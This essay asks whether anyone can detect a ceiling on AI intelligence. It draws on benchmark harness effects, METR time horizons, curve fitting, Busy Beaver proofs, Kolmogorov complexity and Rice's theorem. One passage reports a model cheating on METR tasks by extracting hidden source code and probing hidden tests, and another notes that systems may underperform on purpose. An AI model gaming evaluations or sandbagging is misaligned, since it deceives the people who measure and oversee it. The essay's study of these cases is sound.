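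The benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. Players must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error, and people can solve all of the games. A program called a harness shows the model each position and passes on its moves. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reports results from two harnesses. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves, and compresses long histories instead of losing them.

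| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (per cent) | Provider Adapter (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

The model could do far better than its Standard scores with no extra reasoning, provided it retained what it had already worked out. The best run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 against $26,000. Someone who saw only the Standard column might miss this and conclude that the model was levelling off somewhere above 60 per cent, since the last two increases in effort added only 4.5 and 3.4 points.

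The scores in the Provider Adapter column are saturated. Effort settings that are up to 45 points apart in the other column are within about three points of each other in this one. ARC Prize still has one way to tell strong players apart, which is to count their actions. At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, Astra used an average of 51.7 per cent fewer actions per level than the human baseline, and a better player might use even fewer.

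OpenAI had found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company was puzzled when the model, which it credits with solving an open problem in mathematics, scored only 7.8 per cent on simple games. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also began dropping the oldest moves. When OpenAI changed both settings, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent.

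According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a standard approach without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair. That is a good reason to treat models alike when ranking them, but testers who want to establish that a model cannot do something have to give it every reasonable chance.

Comparing scores from different harnesses can exaggerate the difference between models. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the most widely shared comparison did this by setting Astra's 99.9 per cent against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8. With the Standard harness for both models, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent. That rise is still very large, but it is about 37 points smaller than the one in the headline comparison.

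An assessor can never try every possible set-up. If new tools and prompts stop raising the score, the assessor has only stopped finding better set-ups, and the next idea might still raise it. A system may also underperform deliberately.

### A ruler with no marks at the far end

METR's time horizon depends on both the task set and the set-up. It is the task length at which a system succeeds half the time, with length measured as the time a skilled person would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the estimate comes from fitting a logistic curve to success rates on tasks of different lengths. This curve is very similar to an item-response curve with task length in place of difficulty, so the estimate needs plenty of tasks that the system fails about half the time.

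METR has few tasks long enough to test the newest systems. In January, METR (2026) expanded its suite to 228 tasks, but only 31 of them take people eight hours or more. METR has timed people on just five of those 31 and estimated the lengths of the rest. In March, METR (2026) noted that no task is longer than 30 hours and that fitting other reasonable curves would cut the horizons of recent models by up to 35 per cent. METR regards any horizon measurement above 16 hours as unreliable.

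In June, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol and got three results, depending on how it counted the attempts in which the model cheated. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer, and in others it used intermediate submissions to uncover the hidden tests.

| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
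|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out altogether | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | far outside the reliable range |

The confidence interval in the middle row runs from less than two working days to more than five working years. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removed the data for several long tasks, which could have narrowed the range. Counting cheating as failure could understate a model's ability, because a model that cheated might also have been able to do the task properly. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement.

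METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing systems on software and research tasks. It based this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That seems a sensible way to judge one model, but nobody can use the conclusion to test whether the trend has changed, because it is partly based on that trend.

### Fitting a curve with a top

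If the answer key is correct, the questions are hard enough and the set-up gives the system ample resources, the laboratory might plot its results over time, fit a curve that levels off, and take that plateau as the ceiling.

The usual choice is the logistic curve. If ability starts at 1 and grows at rate 1 towards a ceiling K, its value at time t is

A(t) = K / (1 + (K − 1) × exp(−t)).

The table compares two such curves, with ceilings of 100 and 1,000, to an exponential, which has no ceiling.

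| Time | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 6.9 | 7.3 | 7.4 |
| 4 | 36 | 52 | 55 |
| 6 | 80 | 288 | 403 |
| 8 | 97 | 749 | 2,981 |

At time 2, the two curves with ceilings stand at 6.9 and 7.3, although one ceiling is ten times the other. METR's confidence intervals often span a factor of two in each direction, which would be too wide to detect such a small gap. The curves differ by a factor of two only after the one with the lower ceiling has passed half that ceiling. In practice, the growth rate is unknown too, and a slightly different rate can offset most of the early difference.

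By time 8 the lower curve has flattened, and fitting a logistic curve to it would give a ceiling close to 100. But a logistic formula always includes a ceiling, K, so the fit will produce a value for K even if growth has only paused. Human skill at Go before 2017, for example, would have fitted such a curve well.

Ord argues that local measurements can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion in ability without strong assumptions about how the speed of progress depends on ability. He treats that speed as a function f of present ability A, so the time needed to climb from ability A₀ to A′ is the integral of 1/f(A) between them. Whether ability grows without limit in a finite time depends on the integral all the way to infinity, and therefore on f at levels that no system has reached. Slow growth at one level can be made up by faster growth at another.

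Ord is writing about explosions, but his argument also applies to ceilings, which in his terms are levels at which f falls to zero. The laboratory can measure f only at levels that its systems have already passed, and f could drop to zero just above them or stay positive forever. Ord still counts local measurements as limited evidence. Their strength depends on whether we have independent grounds for thinking that f is a simple function, and nobody has offered very strong grounds for thinking so in the case of intelligence.

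Growth can also stop accelerating when no ceiling is near. Each round of improvement takes time, for example to train a model or build a chip factory, and Ord thinks it very unlikely that this time can shrink to nothing. Growth speeds up while the rounds are getting shorter. Once they can't get any shorter, the growth rate stops rising, but ability may keep growing exponentially for a long time.

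Extrapolating upwards relies on assumptions about f too. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced METR's time horizon, found that naively extending the trend would put systems at month-long tasks between mid-2028 and mid-2031. The paper warns that the trend might change and might not apply to real work. Forecasts can also be too low. Using data up to April 2026, one team predicted that models answering without written reasoning would reach a horizon of 30 minutes by the end of the decade. A few months later, the same team's *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* found that Astra was already at roughly 30 minutes.

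### Estimating the error that nobody can remove

Statisticians can look for a ceiling more directly by estimating the error that would remain for the best possible predictor. Suppose that, of every 100 patients with identical medical records, 10 have a certain disease. Even the cleverest doctor who sees only the record can do no better than predict that all 100 are healthy, and will be wrong about 10 of them. The irreducible error is the average of this lowest possible error rate over all possible records.

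In real data, hardly any two records are identical, so researchers have to estimate this quantity indirectly. Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved a useful result in 1967 about a very crude method, which predicts each case by copying the outcome of the most similar earlier case. When there are two possible outcomes and unlimited data, its error R satisfies

R\* ≤ R ≤ 2R\*(1 − R\*),

where R\* is the irreducible error. If the crude method is wrong 18 per cent of the time, the irreducible error lies between 10 and 18 per cent. A crude system can therefore put a limit on every other system, including ones far more intelligent.

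This is close to what the fifth system would need to support its claim, but the assumptions are strict. Nobody has unlimited data, and with complicated inputs such as images, the most similar earlier case may still be very different. The cases must also be independent draws from the same source. Most importantly, the limit applies only to predictors that see the same inputs, just as in weather forecasting.

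Researchers who train language models estimate a floor by fitting a curve. The quantity they follow is the loss, which is lower the more probability the model gives to the words that actually come next. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of adjustable values in the model and D is the amount of training text. As both grow, the last two terms shrink towards zero, and the loss approaches E. Their estimate of E was 1.69.

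In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI reconstructed much of the data from a graph in the original paper, repeated the fit and got 1.82. This small difference greatly changes the estimate of how much room is left for improvement. For a model with 70 billion values trained on 1.4 trillion units of text, the first formula gives a loss of 1.94 and the second gives 1.97. But the part of that loss that further growth could remove is 0.25 under the first formula and 0.16 under the second, which is more than a third lower.

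The loss floor, E, is the loss that remains when models of one design, trained on one kind of text, become infinitely large. It may include both true unpredictability in the text and patterns that this design cannot learn. The formula also assumes that the same power laws continue far beyond the largest model in the fit. Even a perfect predictor of human text would not necessarily be the best at solving problems.

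### When the ceiling was known in advance

In 2021, Andy Jones ran experiments in which the levelling-off could be compared with the true limit. Jones trained programs similar to AlphaGo Zero on Hex, a board game in which two players take turns placing pieces and each tries to connect their own pair of opposite sides. The boards were small, from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9, because researchers already knew what perfect play looked like at those sizes.

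On every board, programs with very little computation played no better than chance. As computation increased, their Elo ratings rose by about 500 points for each tenfold increase, until they levelled off at perfect play. Each step up in board size multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by about seven. Jones could use the curves from smaller boards to predict the results on larger ones.

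These experiments are the best case for reading a limit from a trend. The curves levelled off at perfect play, and the pattern held from one size to the next. But Jones knew that the plateau was the ceiling because he had an independent standard of perfect play. If he had stopped training early, or used a design that could not learn some necessary tactic, the curve might have flattened below that standard, and he could not have told from its shape alone that it had fallen short. For intelligence in general, we have neither such a standard nor a series of smaller solved versions to extrapolate from.

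### Past announcements of a wall

People have announced the end of AI progress several times based on plateaus. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the field's main approach, published the essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in March 2022, a year before OpenAI released GPT-4.

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pre-training had levelled off. In pre-training, a model learns to predict huge quantities of text. In December, OpenAI announced o3, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, and claimed that it scored about 25 per cent on the maths benchmark FrontierMath, where earlier models had scored around 2 per cent. After the release of GPT-5 in August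 2025 disappointed many users, Cal Newport asked in the New Yorker whether AI might not get much better.

Later results do not fit a general halt in progress. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on METR's figures of January 2026, calculates that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. On ARC-AGI-3 with the official harness, GPT-5.5 scored 0.4 per cent, GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8 and GPT-6 Astra 62.7. The rise to 80.3 per cent on SWE-bench Pro is harder to interpret because so many of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

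Sutskever's narrower claim has held up better. OpenAI released the large model in question as GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and withdrew it from its API within months. Developers then turned most of their attention to training models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, and to letting them reason for longer. Returns from one method seem to have slowed, and developers got round this by finding another. In the terms of the first section, they may have been nearing a limit of their data or algorithms, with much higher intelligence still possible.

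Progress from the newer method may also slow. *METR Time Horizons* predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once this kind of training takes up a sizeable share of spending on computation and can no longer grow so fast. Ord points out that the method relies on checkable answers, and that performance may level off where there are none. Neither point is evidence that progress has already slowed. METR's June measurement could not have detected a moderate slowdown, because its estimates for a single model ranged from 11 to over 270 hours.

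Unsolved problems also give mixed evidence. By late October 2026, Epoch AI listed 17 of the 68 problems in FrontierMath Erdős as solved, by people or by AI. The field is still advancing, but the count does not measure how fast AI systems alone are improving. The evidence to that date supports a slowdown in one method and a shortage of tests that could detect a wider slowdown.

This record does not show that the next announcement will be wrong, because every announcement made before the limit is reached is false, however close the limit is. The record shows that people are bad at telling a plateau from a ceiling, but not how far above us the ceiling is.

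### Causes of a plateau and how to check for them

Several of these causes can act at once. In SWE-bench Verified, for example, strict tests held scores down while memorised answers pushed them up.

| Cause of the plateau | Check that would expose it |
|---|---|
| Wrong answers in the key | Work out independently the questions that strong systems all miss, and a sample of those they get right |
| Hidden tests that are too strict or too weak | Run several different correct solutions and some incomplete ones through them |
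| Memorised answers that have inflated earlier scores | Compare results on new, private questions of the same difficulty |
| Saturation | Add harder questions, or measure something with room left, such as the number of moves |
| A restrictive set-up | Test again with memory, tools and more computation, changing one thing at a time |
| Cheating that testers count as failure | Read the attempts, fix the loopholes and run the tasks again |
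| Too little information in the task | Give every system better data and see whether all of them improve |
| One method or data source running out | Try a different design or kind of training |
| Slow rounds of improvement, or a shortage of money or chips | Compare gains per round and per unit of computation, not per month |
| A ceiling for all systems of the stated kind | No pattern in the scores is enough; it takes a proof or a complete search |

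## Proving that nothing better exists

Ruling out faults in the test does not prove that systems of the stated kind can't do better. For some problems, mathematicians and engineers have proved that no better solution exists. These proofs cover every possible solution, including those nobody has tried, and many are easy to check.

### A certificate that anyone can check

A workshop mixes two kinds of paint and wants to make as much as possible. A litre of the first kind takes 1 gram of dye and 3 grams of hardener, and a litre of the second takes 2 grams of dye and 1 gram of hardener. The workshop has 4 grams of dye and 6 grams of hardener. If it makes x litres of the first kind and y litres of the second, it has to maximise x + y subject to

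x + 2y ≤ 4 and 3x + y ≤ 6, where x and y are not negative.

One plan is x = 1.6 and y = 1.2, which uses up both ingredients and makes 2.8 litres. The staff could try a thousand other plans, find that they all make less, and still not be sure. But a proof takes one line. Multiply the dye limit by 0.4 and the hardener limit by 0.2, then add the two:

0.4(x + 2y) + 0.2(3x + y) ≤ 0.4 × 4 + 0.2 × 6.

The left side simplifies to x + y and the right side to 2.8, so no plan can make more than 2.8 litres.

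The multipliers 0.4 and 0.2 are an optimality certificate, a checkable argument that no better solution exists. Whoever checks them doesn't need to know whether they came from a lucky guess or from a far more intelligent system. Problems of this type are called linear programs, and mathematicians proved in the 1940s that every linear program with a maximum has such a certificate.

Worse multipliers still give a limit, though a looser one. With 0.5 and 0.2, the same sum gives 1.1x + 1.2y ≤ 3.2, so x + y cannot exceed 3.2. A workshop that had only found the plan x = 1, y = 1.5, which makes 2.5 litres, would know that it could gain at most 0.7 litres. Researchers often settle for a margin like this on very large problems. In a challenge to find the shortest route through 1.9 million towns and cities, they have proved that the best known route is at most about 0.05 per cent longer than the shortest,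 but nobody knows whether a shorter one exists.

### Checkers and noisy channels

Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues announced in 2007 that they had solved checkers by proving that the game is a draw if neither player makes a mistake. Their computers did not have to look at all of the roughly 5 × 10²⁰ positions, because proving that Black can always get at least a draw only requires finding one good move for Black in each position that arises and then following every reply by White. The computers did this for both sides until they reached positions with ten pieces or fewer, which they had already solved by working backwards from the end of the game.

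No opponent, however intelligent, can beat a checkers player who follows these strategies. But the proof covers only the result a player can guarantee. A player who sets traps might win more often against weak opponents than one who simply plays safe, and checkers programs could keep getting better at beating them.

Claude Shannon found a limit for communication in 1948. Suppose a noisy line has an 11 per cent chance of flipping each bit, and the sender transmits 1,000 bits. About 110 of them will flip, in one of roughly 2⁵⁰⁰ likely patterns. Each message needs about 2⁵⁰⁰ of the possible received strings to itself, or the receiver will confuse it with another message. There are only 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings, which leaves room for about 2⁵⁰⁰ messages. So 1,000 transmitted bits can reliably carry at most about 500 bits of information, whatever the code.

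Shannon also proved that codes close to the limit exist, but he did not say how to build practical ones. Practical codes fell well short of it until 1993, when a group of engineers in France presented a much better family. By 2001, researchers had designed codes that needed only about 1 per cent more signal power in simulations than the limit requires. Because engineers knew the limit, they could tell before 1993 that much better codes were possible, and they can tell now that hardly anything is left to gain. People who build AI systems have no known limit to compare against, so they can't tell how much is left to gain.

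### The fifth Busy Beaver

The proofs in checkers and communication show a limit on results. The Busy Beaver game, which the mathematician Tibor Radó introduced in 1962, is closer to the laboratory's situation because its players look for the best program in a class.

The programs are Turing machines, simple computers with a tape of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. A head reads one cell at a time. The machine is always in one of n states, and each state has at most one rule for reading a 0 and one for reading a 1. The rule gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. A machine stops when it reaches a combination that has no rule. Every machine starts in state A on a tape of zeros. Among the n-state machines that eventually stop, the winner is the one that takes the most steps, and S(n) is that number of steps.

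Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found this five-state machine in 1989:

| State | If the head reads 0 | If the head reads 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Write 1, move right, go to B | Write 1, move left, go to C |
| B | Write 1, move right, go to C | Write 1, move right, go to B |
| C | Write 1, move right, go to D | Write 0, move left, go to E |
| D | Write 1, move left, go to A | Write 1, move left, go to D |
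| E | Stop | Write 0, move left, go to A |

The five-state busy beaver writes a 1 in each of its first four steps and then turns back. It stops after 47,176,870 steps, when it first reads a 0 in state E.

*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes how this record turned out to be the limit. The first three values of S are 1, 6 and 21. In 1963 Radó called the fourth "entirely hopeless at present", but Allen Brady published a proof in 1983 that it is 107. That year, a competition in Dortmund produced a five-state machine that took 134,467 steps. Marxen and Buntrock's machine took about 350 times as many. In 1990, Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove that their machine was the winner. Thirty years later nobody had found a better one, so the computer scientist Scott Aaronson conjectured that none existed.

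Aaronson inferred that the record was the maximum because no one had beaten it, and he turned out to be right. But a machine that has run for a trillion steps might still stop on the next one, so to confirm the maximum, someone had to prove that every five-state machine still running after 47,176,870 steps would run forever.

In 2022, Tristan Stérin set up a website where volunteers could work on this together. Hundreds of people took part, and most of them had no academic post. The proof they completed in 2024 has three stages.

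1. **List the machines.** There are 21¹⁰ possible tables of rules, or about 16.7 trillion. Most of them need no separate check. If a machine's first rule sends it to the right forever without leaving state A, its other nine rules never matter, so one argument covers all 21⁹ ways of filling them in. The volunteers also skipped machines that differ only in the names of their states. This left 181,385,789.
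2. **Run general methods on them.** Some of these methods look for a loop. Most of the others look for a set of situations that includes the starting position, that the machine can never leave, and in which it never stops. A set like this proves that the machine runs forever.
3. **Deal with the rest one at a time.** Thirteen machines needed individual proofs. One of them does enter a loop, but only after about 5.4 × 10⁵¹ steps, far too many for a computer to simulate one by one.

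The set in the second stage does the same job as the multipliers in the paint example. It may be hard to find, but anyone who has it can check it mechanically.

Earlier work had shown why checking matters. Brady had gone through his last four-state machines on long printouts and determined "to the author's satisfaction" that none would stop. In 2003 Georgi Georgiev reported that his program had settled all but 43 five-state machines, but the program was about 6,000 lines of undocumented code. The volunteers used Coq, a program that checks each step of a formal proof. An anonymous contributor known as mxdys put the whole argument into Coq, including the list of machines. A laptop can check it in about 45 minutes. Someone who trusts Coq needs to read only the 121 lines that state the theorem and define its terms.

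Brady's prediction was wrong, though Blanchard and colleagues consider it lucky that no five-state machine was harder. The class of five-state machines also had advantages that a class of AI systems would lack. It contained a finite number of very simple programs, and each either stopped or didn't, so nobody could dispute a program's score.

### Why six states are harder

With six states, about 33 billion machines remain after the same reductions. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, the current record holder, which mxdys found in June 2025, runs for more than 2↑↑↑5 steps. A tower of four twos, 2^(2^(2^2)), equals 65,536. A tower of 65,536 twos is too large to write out, and 2↑↑↑5 is a tower of twos whose height is that number. A longer-running machine might go unnoticed because nobody has found a shortcut for simulating it.

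Other six-state machines lead to unsolved problems in number theory. One of them, Antihydra, repeatedly replaces a number x with 3x/2 if x is even and with (3x − 1)/2 if x is odd. Starting from 8, this gives the list 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135, 202, 303 and so on. Antihydra stops if the list ever contains more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones.

If odd and even numbers turn up like heads and tails, the probability of this has more than 224 million zeros after the decimal point, according to Blanchard and colleagues. But the list isn't random, and nobody has proved that it will keep behaving as if it were. Such estimates have also failed before. Poor probabilistic models give some machines a 100% chance of stopping, although mathematicians have proved that those machines never stop.

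When Blanchard and colleagues wrote, about 1,214 six-state machines remained unsettled. BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), a monthly newsletter, reports that the number fell by a further 4.37 per cent in March 2026, which would leave about 1,160. Blanchard and colleagues predict that nobody will ever prove the sixth value, though they joke that such predictions are a tradition in the field.

AI systems have started to help with these proofs. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* reports a best AI success rate of 58 per cent on the first 100 lemmas, or intermediate steps, of the four-state proof. *Opus 4.6 is great at formal proofs (Rocq/Lean4)* (Stérin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 proved 258 of the 260 lemmas. The original proofs were already public, so the model may have seen them in training, although 70 per cent of its proofs were shorter than the originals.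 A Russian news report, *ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности для 11 машин* (2026), describes a system built on Google's Gemini that discovered and formally proved rules for 11 six-state machines, each rule covering many steps at once. The system did not determine whether any of the 11 machines stops, because the rules lead to problems much like Antihydra's.

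Mathematicians may be unable to prove the sixth value for now, or ever. But nobody has shown that a proof is impossible, and a more capable mathematician, human or machine, might find one.

### A value that set theory cannot settle

For larger machines, even unlimited mathematical talent would not be enough without new axioms. Most mathematicians work in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF), a formal system, which is a fixed set of axioms and rules in which proofs can be checked mechanically. They usually add one more axiom, but it makes no difference here. In 2016 Stefan O'Rear designed a machine with 748 states that goes through every possible proof in ZF and stops only if it finds a contradiction, such as a proof that 0 = 1.

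Assuming that ZF has no contradictions, it cannot prove the value of S(748):

1. Suppose ZF could prove that S(748) is some number m.
2. Since O'Rear's machine never finds a contradiction, it is still running after m steps. ZF could verify this, because it takes only a finite calculation, although an impossibly long one in practice.
3. No machine with 748 states stops after more than m steps, so ZF could conclude that O'Rear's machine never stops.
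4. ZF would then have proved that it contains no contradictions.
5. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules this out for any consistent system of this kind.

In a comment on Aaronson's *The Busy Beaver Frontier*, the logician Harvey Friedman states that for every n of 748 or more and every m, ZF cannot prove that the nth Busy Beaver number is m.

S(748) is still a definite number, and at least one machine achieves it. Someone could write down such a machine by chance, but nobody could prove in ZF that no other 748-state machine runs longer before stopping. Stronger axioms would help with O'Rear's machine, since anyone who assumes that ZF is consistent can conclude that it never stops. Other 748-state machines might need further axioms, and a larger machine can search for contradictions in the stronger system in the same way.

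Nobody knows the smallest number of states at which this happens. In *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, Yedidia and Aaronson (2016) asked whether the number was closer to 10 or to a million, and gave the first explicit example. The table follows the history in BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* but omits a few intermediate records.

| States | Date | Found by | Support for the claim |
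|---|---|---|---|
| 7,910 | May 2016 | Yedidia and Aaronson | Relies on a result by Friedman without a published proof |
| 748 | May 2016 | Stefan O'Rear | Program code |
| 745 | July 2023 | Johannes Riebel | Bachelor's thesis with a careful account of O'Rear's result |
| 432 | August 2025 | Andrew Wade | Program code |
| 335 | 11 October 2026 | Jeff Ketchersid | Message in a chat group |
| 254 | 13 October 2026 | "Mira", using ChatGPT | Formal proof in Rocq, the new name for Coq |
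| 230 | 19 October 2026 | Elliot Glazer, using ChatGPT | Formal proof in Rocq |
| 215 | 21 October 2026 | Vladimir Reshetnikov | Formal proof in Rocq |

The lowest three figures have the strongest kind of support, but they are also the newest. A proof assistant checks that a conclusion follows from the definitions, but people still have to check that the definitions describe ZF and the right machine. If the claim for 215 holds up, the threshold is at least 6 and at most 215. Aaronson has conjectured that it is 20 or lower. After the discovery that six-state machines can run for so long, he wrote in a comment on *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* that he should lower his expectation.

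### Why nobody can certify the shortest program

Finding the shortest program that prints a given string is another search for the best member of a class. The length of that program is the string's Kolmogorov complexity, K, which Legg and Hutter use to weight environments.

Proving that K is at most some number is often easy, because a single program of that length that prints the string is enough. The first million binary digits of π look random, and someone who did not recognise them might decide after years of effort that no program much shorter than the string could print them. A colleague who did recognise them could refute this with a few lines of code.

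Proving that no shorter program exists is much harder. One approach would be to run all the shorter programs side by side and keep a record of the shortest one that has printed the string and stopped. After some finite time, the record holder will be the shortest such program of all, and the record will never change again. But an observer couldn't tell when this had happened, because some of the shorter programs would still be running, and one of them might be about to print the string. To know when to give up, the observer would need to know how long the slowest stopping program of each length takes, and those running times are another form of the Busy Beaver values.

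Gregory Chaitin proved in the 1970s that this difficulty affects proof as well as search. The proof starts with a number n and any consistent formal system F that can reason about programs.

1. Write a program that goes through all the proofs in F, one after another. It looks for a proof that some string x has K(x) greater than n. When it finds one, it prints x and stops.
2. Most of this program is the same for every n. Suppose that the fixed part takes 1,000 bits. If n is 2,000, writing n takes another 11 bits, or about 22 with marks to show where the number ends. The whole program is then about 1,022 bits long.
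3. Suppose the program finds such a proof and prints x. Then a program of about 1,022 bits prints x, so K(x) is at most about 1,022.
4. But F has proved that K(x) is greater than 2,000. Since F could also follow the program's run and prove that K(x) is at most 1,022, it would contradict itself.
5. A consistent system therefore has no such proof for any string whatsoever.

Strings with K greater than 2,000 are common. There are 2³⁰⁰⁰ strings of 3,000 bits and fewer than 2²⁰⁰¹ programs of up to 2,000 bits, and each program prints at most one string. Anyone who tosses a coin 3,000 times will almost certainly produce a string with K above 2,000, but will never be able to prove in F that its K is that high.

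A system with more axioms may have a higher threshold, because describing its axioms makes the search program longer, but it will still have one. Certificates can exist below the threshold. People can keep finding shorter programs above it and proving that they work, but if a program's length is far above the threshold, they can't prove that it is anywhere near the shortest.

### Predictors that nobody can certify

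In 2006, Legg applied similar reasoning to systems that learn. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* considers predictors, which are programs that see a sequence one bit at a time and guess the next bit. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg gives predictors unlimited time, memory and data, and considers only sequences that some program can generate.

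His first result is that every predictor fails on some sequence. In that sequence, each bit is the opposite of the predictor's guess, so the predictor is wrong every time, which is worse than tossing a coin. A program only slightly longer than the predictor can generate the sequence by running the predictor and reversing each guess. Adding randomness to the predictor does not help much, since the sequence can always continue with the bit to which the predictor gives the lower probability.

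No computable predictor can learn to predict every computable sequence. Solomonoff's theory of induction, which AIXI uses to learn about its environment, can predict them all, but no program can compute it exactly.

Legg then considers a more modest goal, a predictor that learns every sequence with a complexity of up to n bits. He proves that any such predictor must itself have a complexity of at least about n bits. If it were much simpler, the sequence that defeats it would also have a complexity below n, so the predictor would have to learn it. The length of a predictor's own program therefore sets a ceiling on the level of complexity up to which it can learn every sequence.

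Predictors close to this ceiling exist. Legg describes one that runs every program of up to n bits and predicts using one whose output matches the sequence so far. To avoid waiting forever for programs that stall, it needs the number of programs that keep producing output. That number is definite and takes only about n bits to write down, but no general method can compute it.

Legg's third result is that, for any consistent formal system that can express claims about these predictors, there is a value of n above which the system cannot prove that any particular predictor learns every sequence up to n bits. The proof resembles Chaitin's. If such proofs existed, a short program could search for one and print the predictor it describes. The predictor would then have a short description, which Legg has already proved impossible. He estimates that this value of n is on the order of 1,000 bits,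 given reasonable choices of formal system and reference machine.

Legg's result leaves plenty of room for proofs about predictors that run quickly and handle a particular kind of data, even though a thousand bits is only 125 characters of ordinary text. His standard is very strict, because it requires success on every sequence up to that complexity, and the sequences that cause trouble are extraordinarily slow to generate. He also proves that one fixed, simple predictor learns every sequence whose nth bit takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to compute, once n is large enough. Nobody will ever meet a sequence outside this group in practice. However, the predictor takes exponential time, so it is too slow to use.

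Legg concludes that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. If he is right, evidence that a powerful system is close to optimal will have to come mostly from testing it.

### Problems without a fastest program

A ceiling claim can also fail because there is no best program to find. Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that some problems have no fastest solution. His speed-up theorem guarantees that for any chosen speed-up, such as from 2ᵗ steps to t steps, there is a problem where every program can be replaced by another that is faster by at least that much on all but a finite number of inputs. In this example, where the first program takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, the second takes at most 1,000. The second can be replaced by a faster program in the same way, and so on without end.

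The theorem applies to any resource that meets Blum's two conditions, which Fox (2024) sets out in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*. The amount used must be defined if and only if the program stops, and there must be a mechanical way to check whether a program used a given amount. Time and memory both meet these conditions.

A system that claimed to have the fastest method for one of Blum's problems would be wrong. It might also be unable to find a faster one, because later work showed that, for large enough speed-ups, no mechanical procedure can turn every program for such a problem into a faster one. But Blum constructed these problems to have no fastest program, and nobody has shown that the tasks people care about are like them. The theorem also allows each faster program a finite number of inputs on which it isn't faster, so on any fixed list of inputs, a program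 that looks up the answers may be as fast as any.

For many ordinary tasks, we can prove useful lower limits on the work required. For example, any method that sorts five items by comparing two at a time needs at least seven comparisons in the worst case. Five items can be in 120 orders, and six comparisons with two possible outcomes each can distinguish at most 64. A method that needs only seven comparisons has been in textbooks for decades.

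A proof of optimality can also be correct but of little practical use. In 1973, Leonid Levin described a search method for problems whose solutions are easy to check. It runs all programs side by side, gives shorter ones a larger share of the time, and checks everything they print. The method is optimal in the sense that it is as fast as any other up to a constant factor. But if the fastest program is 100 bits long, that factor can be about 2¹⁰⁰, so large that almost any ordinary program would be faster.

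### Can anyone recognise superintelligence?

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) makes the broader claim that people may not know when superintelligent machines have arrived, because no algorithm can decide whether a machine displays superintelligence. This would be a serious obstacle to certifying the limit of intelligence, since an assessor would need to be able to recognise a very high level of it.

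The argument uses Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953. The theorem concerns properties of what a program computes, meaning the output it gives for each input. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can solve the halting problem, which is to decide for every program whether it eventually stops. For any program T, one can write a second program that runs T and then, if T stops, answers questions exactly as some superintelligent system would. The second program displays superintelligence if and only if T stops. An algorithm that could recognise superintelligence in every program would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm can exist. Alfonseca and colleagues use the same method to argue that no algorithm can decide whether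 an arbitrary program will harm people.

Fox replies that Rice's theorem does not apply to every trait of a machine. It covers a trait only if any two machines that compute the same outputs either both have it or both lack it. Some traits depend on how a machine works. For example, some machines have exactly five states and others don't, and anyone can decide whether a machine does by counting.

Fox conjectures that intelligence, too, depends on how a machine works, because it depends on speed. He imagines a version of ChatGPT that took a year to answer every question. Its answers might be impressive, but the delay would affect how intelligent people thought it was. Programmers can slow any program down as much as they like without changing its output, for example by adding pointless loops. If intelligence requires answers within some time limit, two programs can give the same answers while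 only one is intelligent, so Rice's theorem does not apply.

The time limit also invalidates the argument from the halting problem. If T stops only after a billion years, the second program will exceed the time limit, so it will not count as intelligent even though T stops.

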